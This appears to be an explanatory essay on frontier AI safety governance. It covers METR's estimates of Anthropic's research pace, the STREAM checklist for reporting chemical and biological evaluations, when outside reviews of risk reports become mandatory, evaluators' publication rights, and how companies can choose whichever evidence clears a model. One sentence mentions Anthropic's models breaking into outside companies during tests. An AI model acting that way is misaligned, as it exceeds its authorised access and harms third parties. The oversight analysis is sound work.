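Dissent is most useful when it comes with a reason. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR offered two explanations for why its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. The first explanation casts doubt on the higher estimate and the second on the lower one, so a dissenting assessor could say which explanation they believed.

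A company could still lower its stated probability from 55% to 45% to avoid the safeguards. Readers could not detect this from one verdict, but they might from a long record. If a company gives a 30% chance of a crossing in ten separate cases, later evidence should show that about three were crossings. Building that record would take a long time, because there would be only a few verdicts a year and some could never be settled.

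### What STREAM asks companies to report

Readers can interpret a probability or a verdict only if they know what the tests were. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a minimum standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It is a checklist of 28 criteria in six groups:

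- what threat the test is relevant to, and which results would show that a model has the dangerous ability or rule it out
- how many questions there are, and who or what grades them
- which version of the model the company tested, with which safeguards on, and how it tried to bring out the model's full ability
- the scores, with their uncertainty
- how people did on the same test, or why a human comparison would not make sense
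- what the company concluded, and how it got there from the results

The last group is the most relevant to combining thresholds with argued judgment. A company should state what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and whether it wrote this down before testing. It should also report notable disagreements about the results, predict how the next models will do, and say how long staff had to interpret the results before release. If a detail would help an attacker, the company can leave it out of the public version, show it to an independent body, and publish a statement from that body.

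*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison counted 23 criteria instead of 28 because some are alternatives to each other. No report met seven of the 23, including the one about evidence that would have changed the conclusion. Each of the other 16 was at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met by at least one.

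Individual tests scored lower than those totals suggest. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The three researchers who scored the tests had all helped write STREAM, and they acknowledged that some of the scoring was subjective. Two of them scored most of the tests independently, and the companies could object before the results were final.

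The missing details could change a reader's conclusions. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on SecureBio's virology questions, the same as its earlier model o1. OpenAI had used an easier version, in which the model picks a single answer. When SecureBio later ran the harder version, o3 did clearly better, scoring 44% to o1's 35%.

The researchers added the human scores missing from Google DeepMind's report. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

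These reports came out before STREAM, and some practices have since improved, such as OpenAI's publication of trigger scores for Astra's biology tests. A company can meet every STREAM criterion with a useless test, because the criteria cover the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. STREAM's first version also does not score red-teaming or uplift trials, so it would leave out most of Anthropic's evidence on novel biological weapons.

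STREAM's criterion about evidence that would change the conclusion leads to another combined design, in which a company chooses its evidence and decision rule before testing. For model M, it might promise to drop the verdict "not crossed" if novices with M finish the laboratory tasks at twice the rate of those without it, or if two of five red-teamers judge M's plans feasible. This makes it harder for the company to dismiss an alarming result afterwards.

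A fixed rule does not help if the company picked the wrong tests, and no plan can anticipate every surprise. Before August 2026, Anthropic probably would not have written a rule about its own models breaking into outside companies during tests. Anthropic therefore needs discretion to consider evidence it did not plan to collect, but it can also use that discretion to explain away a bad result.

### When outside review becomes mandatory

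Anthropic's current policy combines thresholds with argued judgment. Its risk reports are narrative, and Anthropic says only that it will "work toward" regular public reviews of them by outsiders. The policy requires a full outside review only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. A report counts as significantly redacted if the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust decides that public readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it.

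Whether Anthropic must have its argument reviewed therefore depends on its own judgment of whether a model has crossed the threshold. The August section on automated research was arguably significantly redacted, but Anthropic's policy did not require a review because Anthropic had concluded that no model had crossed the threshold. METR reviewed the section anyway and questioned that conclusion.

The condition about redactions also has a gap, because a company that leaves evidence out of a report altogether has nothing to redact. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, yet relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. Anthropic could close both gaps by requiring a review whenever a threshold verdict depends on important non-public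 evidence, whatever the verdict is.

The Trust can request a review at any time, which is a useful fallback, although that review may be private. The terms of a mandatory review are strong as written. The reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and must say whether the evidence is sufficient, where they disagree, and whether any redaction matters to that disagreement. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

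The review may come too late to affect a decision. Anthropic's executives approve the report before reviewers receive it. The company sends it to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and asks them to publish their reviews within 30 days. Anthropic may later require reviewers to finish before the board sees the report. METR's voluntary reviews of the August report came out 67 and 83 days after it did. By then, Anthropic had published system cards for two newer models.

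### The terms on which METR works

A reviewer's freedom to disagree depends on what the company can stop them from publishing. METR (2026) has shown it will disagree openly, as it did over Anthropic's February report, but its formal protection against being blocked from publishing has varied a good deal, even within 2026.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of these companies had the right to approve the report, but each could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its private information. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto their review of the misalignment section.

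METR's new approach to risk assessment, published that month, lets it disclose whether a company used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

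| Work | Could the company stop publication? | What readers learn about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | No, but it could withdraw silently | Only those METR considered highly relevant |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Yes | That Anthropic made none |
| New terms, October 2026 | No | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them |

METR's study of Anthropic's research pace shows how the new disclosure right helps readers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could say so, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz noticed, for example, that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of what might slow further acceleration. Readers could not check METR's conclusion on that point, but they knew that the analysis had been redacted, which METR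 would not necessarily have told them in the early-2026 pilot.

Publication rights do not make a reviewer fully independent. Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the study, according to Bot Mutiny, though it did accept free use of Anthropic's models. But METR can do this work only if companies give it access, and it has acknowledged that this affected its reporting in the pilot. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, it was slow to challenge redactions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though regulators and customers would find these especially useful.

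Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can judge their work. If a reviewer publishes only a judgment, readers cannot tell whether the investigation was careful or lenient. METR's study fell well short of Cotra's standard because of its redactions. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, says that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

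### Choosing the kinder route

The most serious objection to combining thresholds with argued judgment is that a company can rely on whichever suits it. It can dismiss an alarming test score by arguing that the test is flawed or, if its argument looks weak, point out that the model did not cross the threshold.

Suppose a test and an expert assessment each clear 30% of dangerous models by mistake and each wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent. If the company can rely on either route to clear a model, the share of dangerous models it clears is

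1 − 0.7² = 51%.

If both routes have to clear the model, the share is 0.3² = 9%.

| Rule | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either route can clear a model | 51% | 1% |
| The company uses only one route | 30% | 10% |
| Both routes must clear a model | 9% | 19% |

The objection is therefore right about a company that chooses its method after seeing the results, because such a company misses more dangerous models than one that uses a single imperfect method. Anthropic did something like this in February, when it could not clear Claude Opus 4.6 with a test and relied on a staff survey instead.

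The company can address this by writing the third rule into its policy before testing, so that either route can raise an alarm but neither can cancel one alone. Evidence the company had not planned to collect could then raise a rating without conditions, but could lower one only if the company published the original result next to the new one and an outside reviewer agreed.

This rule nearly doubles the false alarms, and it would probably have caused one in February. A 19% false-alarm rate is acceptable if an alarm leads first to a full assessment and an outside review, as in the designs above. If every alarm led straight to a pause, companies would have a strong reason to make both routes less sensitive.

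The benefit is also smaller when the two routes tend to be wrong about the same models, as they might if the same staff run the tests and write the argument. If they are always wrong about the same models, all three rules clear 30% of dangerous models. Outside reviewers help most with this problem if they run their own tests, and least if they only read the company's report.

A company could still ignore its own rule, but outsiders could catch this more easily than a bad judgment about risk. Anthropic promises to have a third party review about once a year whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The reviewer could check whether the company had used an argument to override an alarm, and would not need to decide how dangerous the model was.
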